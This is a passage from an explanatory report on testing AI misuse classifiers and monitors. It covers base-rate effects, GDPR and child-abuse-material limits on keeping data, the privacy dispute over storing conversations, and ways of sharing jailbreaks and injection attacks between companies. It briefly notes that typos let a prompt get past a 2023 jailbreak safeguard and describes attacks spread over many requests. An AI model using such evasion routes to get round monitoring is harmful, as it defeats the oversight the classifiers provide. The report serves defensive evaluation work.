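Suppose that half of the test examples are attacks, and that 70% of the examples with a score of 0.7 are attacks, which is odds of 7 to 3. If attacks make up 1% of live traffic, the same score means odds of about 0.024 to 1, or a probability of 2.3%. An operator who sent everything scoring above 0.7 to reviewers could find much less misuse than expected. Correcting the scores for live traffic requires an estimate of the live base rate, which the operator can't measure well without somebody reading conversations.

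### Legal limits on keeping test data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets companies collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes", and forbids later uses that are incompatible with them. It treats scientific research as compatible with the original purpose if suitable safeguards are in place. That helps researchers study chats people wrote for other reasons, but it's less clear whether a company's routine tests of its own product count as research.

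Under a second principle, companies may keep data that identify people only as long as their purpose requires. Research can justify longer storage, again with safeguards. The law also restricts data about health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and several other sensitive subjects, which people often discuss with chatbots. Data about criminal offences have their own restrictions, so labelling an identifiable person's conversation "attempted fraud" for use as a test example could create a legal problem.

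These rules don't apply to truly anonymous data. But deleting a name may not make a conversation anonymous if the user has described a rare illness and a small employer. The more context researchers remove to prevent identification, the harder it is to tell whether the user meant harm.

Deleting old conversations can bias the data left for testing. Under its 30-day rule, Anthropic automatically deletes conversations unless its safety systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them. An archive from six months earlier would therefore contain mostly flagged conversations, and running a new classifier on it would reveal few attacks that the old one missed. The archive would also contain too little ordinary traffic to measure false positives. An operator could reduce the problem by labelling a random sample before the deadline and keeping the totals, but totals can't show how a future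 classifier would score those conversations.

Child sexual abuse images are a harder case because holding them can be a crime whatever the purpose. US federal law bans possession, so an outside researcher can't simply collect such images to test a classifier. Federal law also requires online services to report apparent abuse material that they discover. OpenAI therefore keeps images flagged as possible abuse material for manual review and reporting, even for customers with zero data retention. Text classifiers are less affected, since the federal possession ban concerns visual material.

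The same problem affects tests of whether an image model can produce abuse material, because a successful test creates an illegal image. In November 2025, the UK government proposed an exception for authorised testers, including AI developers and child-protection organisations such as the Internet Watch Foundation. The exception was for testing models before release, and would not have allowed researchers in general to build a shared collection of illegal images for comparing classifiers.

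### The dispute over monitoring and access

Privacy advocates object that monitoring treats every user as a possible offender to find a few real ones. People may avoid asking about an illness, an abusive partner or a legal problem if they think somebody could read the conversation. The low base rate of attacks strengthens this objection, since reviewers in the earlier example would open more than 100 harmless conversations for every attack they found.

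Stored conversations can also be used in ways that users never expected. In 2025, the court hearing *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. Courts and regulators can override a company's promise to delete data, and thieves might steal whatever the company keeps.

Businesses have other reasons to refuse. Some must restrict who sees privileged legal material, drug-safety reports or other non-public information. Anthropic says many businesses told it that only their own trained and cleared staff should review flags. If another company began storing their data, they might also have to notify all their customers and change contracts.

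Those who favour access reply that some dangerous misuse cannot be detected without stored conversations. In a risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic expected its 30-day rule to be unpopular but called it "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". Zhang and colleagues strengthened this case by using self-assessment of conversations to uncover large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. Outside evaluators have a separate complaint, which is that only a model's developer has its private traffic. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this traffic provides the strongest evidence about how the model will behave in use.

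The two sides disagree less about detection than the debate over retention suggests. Both new systems are meant to connect many requests without letting the developer's staff read them, so the developer may not need to hold readable copies for detection. But to measure missed attacks, a person or another classifier has to examine conversations that nobody flagged. A second classifier may share the first one's blind spots. Having the customer's own staff read a small random sample would expose far fewer people than giving outsiders the full logs, but the customer would then be judging its own traffic.

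### Secure access, synthetic copies and shared attacks

Secure access lets approved researchers work with real conversations under restrictions instead of downloading a public copy. Akpinar and colleagues used a collection of conversations with signs of delusion that has both a public and a controlled version. They could extract 177 separate replies from the public annotations, while the controlled version gave them 6,237 replies from 705 conversations, in their original order.

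Having the replies in order let the researchers measure how often a risk recurred from one reply to the next. After a reply containing one type of risk, the next reply contained the same type 3.6 to 7.3 times as often as it would have if the replies were independent. This can't be measured from isolated public excerpts, and a misuse classifier that looks for an attack spread over many messages also needs the messages in order. The larger collection contained too many replies for the researchers to check them all, so they reported how often the classifiers flagged something but didn't estimate what share of those flags were correct. Other researchers would also need permission to repeat the test.

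Synthetic copies are easier to share, but they can leave out what makes real conversations difficult. Akpinar and colleagues excluded requests for role-play from their synthetic data. A language model flagged 26.7% of replies in the Replika conversations for claiming a physical body. About 77% of the flagged replies contained actions between asterisks, the way people write stage directions in role-play, compared with 25% of the other replies. The model may have wrongly flagged fiction as a literal claim, or the trained classifiers may have missed real claims because their training data contained so little role-play, and the synthetic test could not have revealed either problem.

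The synthetic prompts for testing the nuclear classifier had a similar limitation. Copying only part of each real attack may work better. The *BrowseSafe++* collection keeps the attackers' exact words but rewrites the web pages around them. The rewriting could still change a classifier's scores, since Biswas found that context affects how an injection scores. Researchers could measure this effect by running one classifier on both the private originals and the rewritten pages, then publishing only the two sets of scores.

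Public conversations that users agreed to release, such as those in WildChat, can also substitute for private ones, but deployment simulation was less accurate with WildChat than with recent ChatGPT traffic. Accuracy may drop further for classifiers that look for deliberate attackers, because attackers have little reason to donate their conversations, though the experiment didn't test this.

AI companies could also share attacks with each other. A reusable jailbreak is the easiest kind to share, because the company can remove the user's request and pass on only the exploit. The recipient can then add its own harmful requests and test its classifier, as Piet and colleagues did with forum jailbreaks. Sharing only these exploits leaves out attacks that work for just one purpose. Reusable exploits were only about a third of the entries in Piet and colleagues' audit, so the shared collection could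 miss most of what people had tried.

Sharing digital fingerprints would reveal less than sharing the exploits. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a text, and two companies can compare codes without exchanging the text. But an exact fingerprint changes if a single letter of the text does. OpenAI's apparent safeguard against known jailbreaks in 2023 had a similar weakness, since typos helped a prompt get past it. Two companies could learn from matching fingerprints that they had both received the same prompt, but a classifier's developers would still need the text to test whether the classifier catches altered versions.
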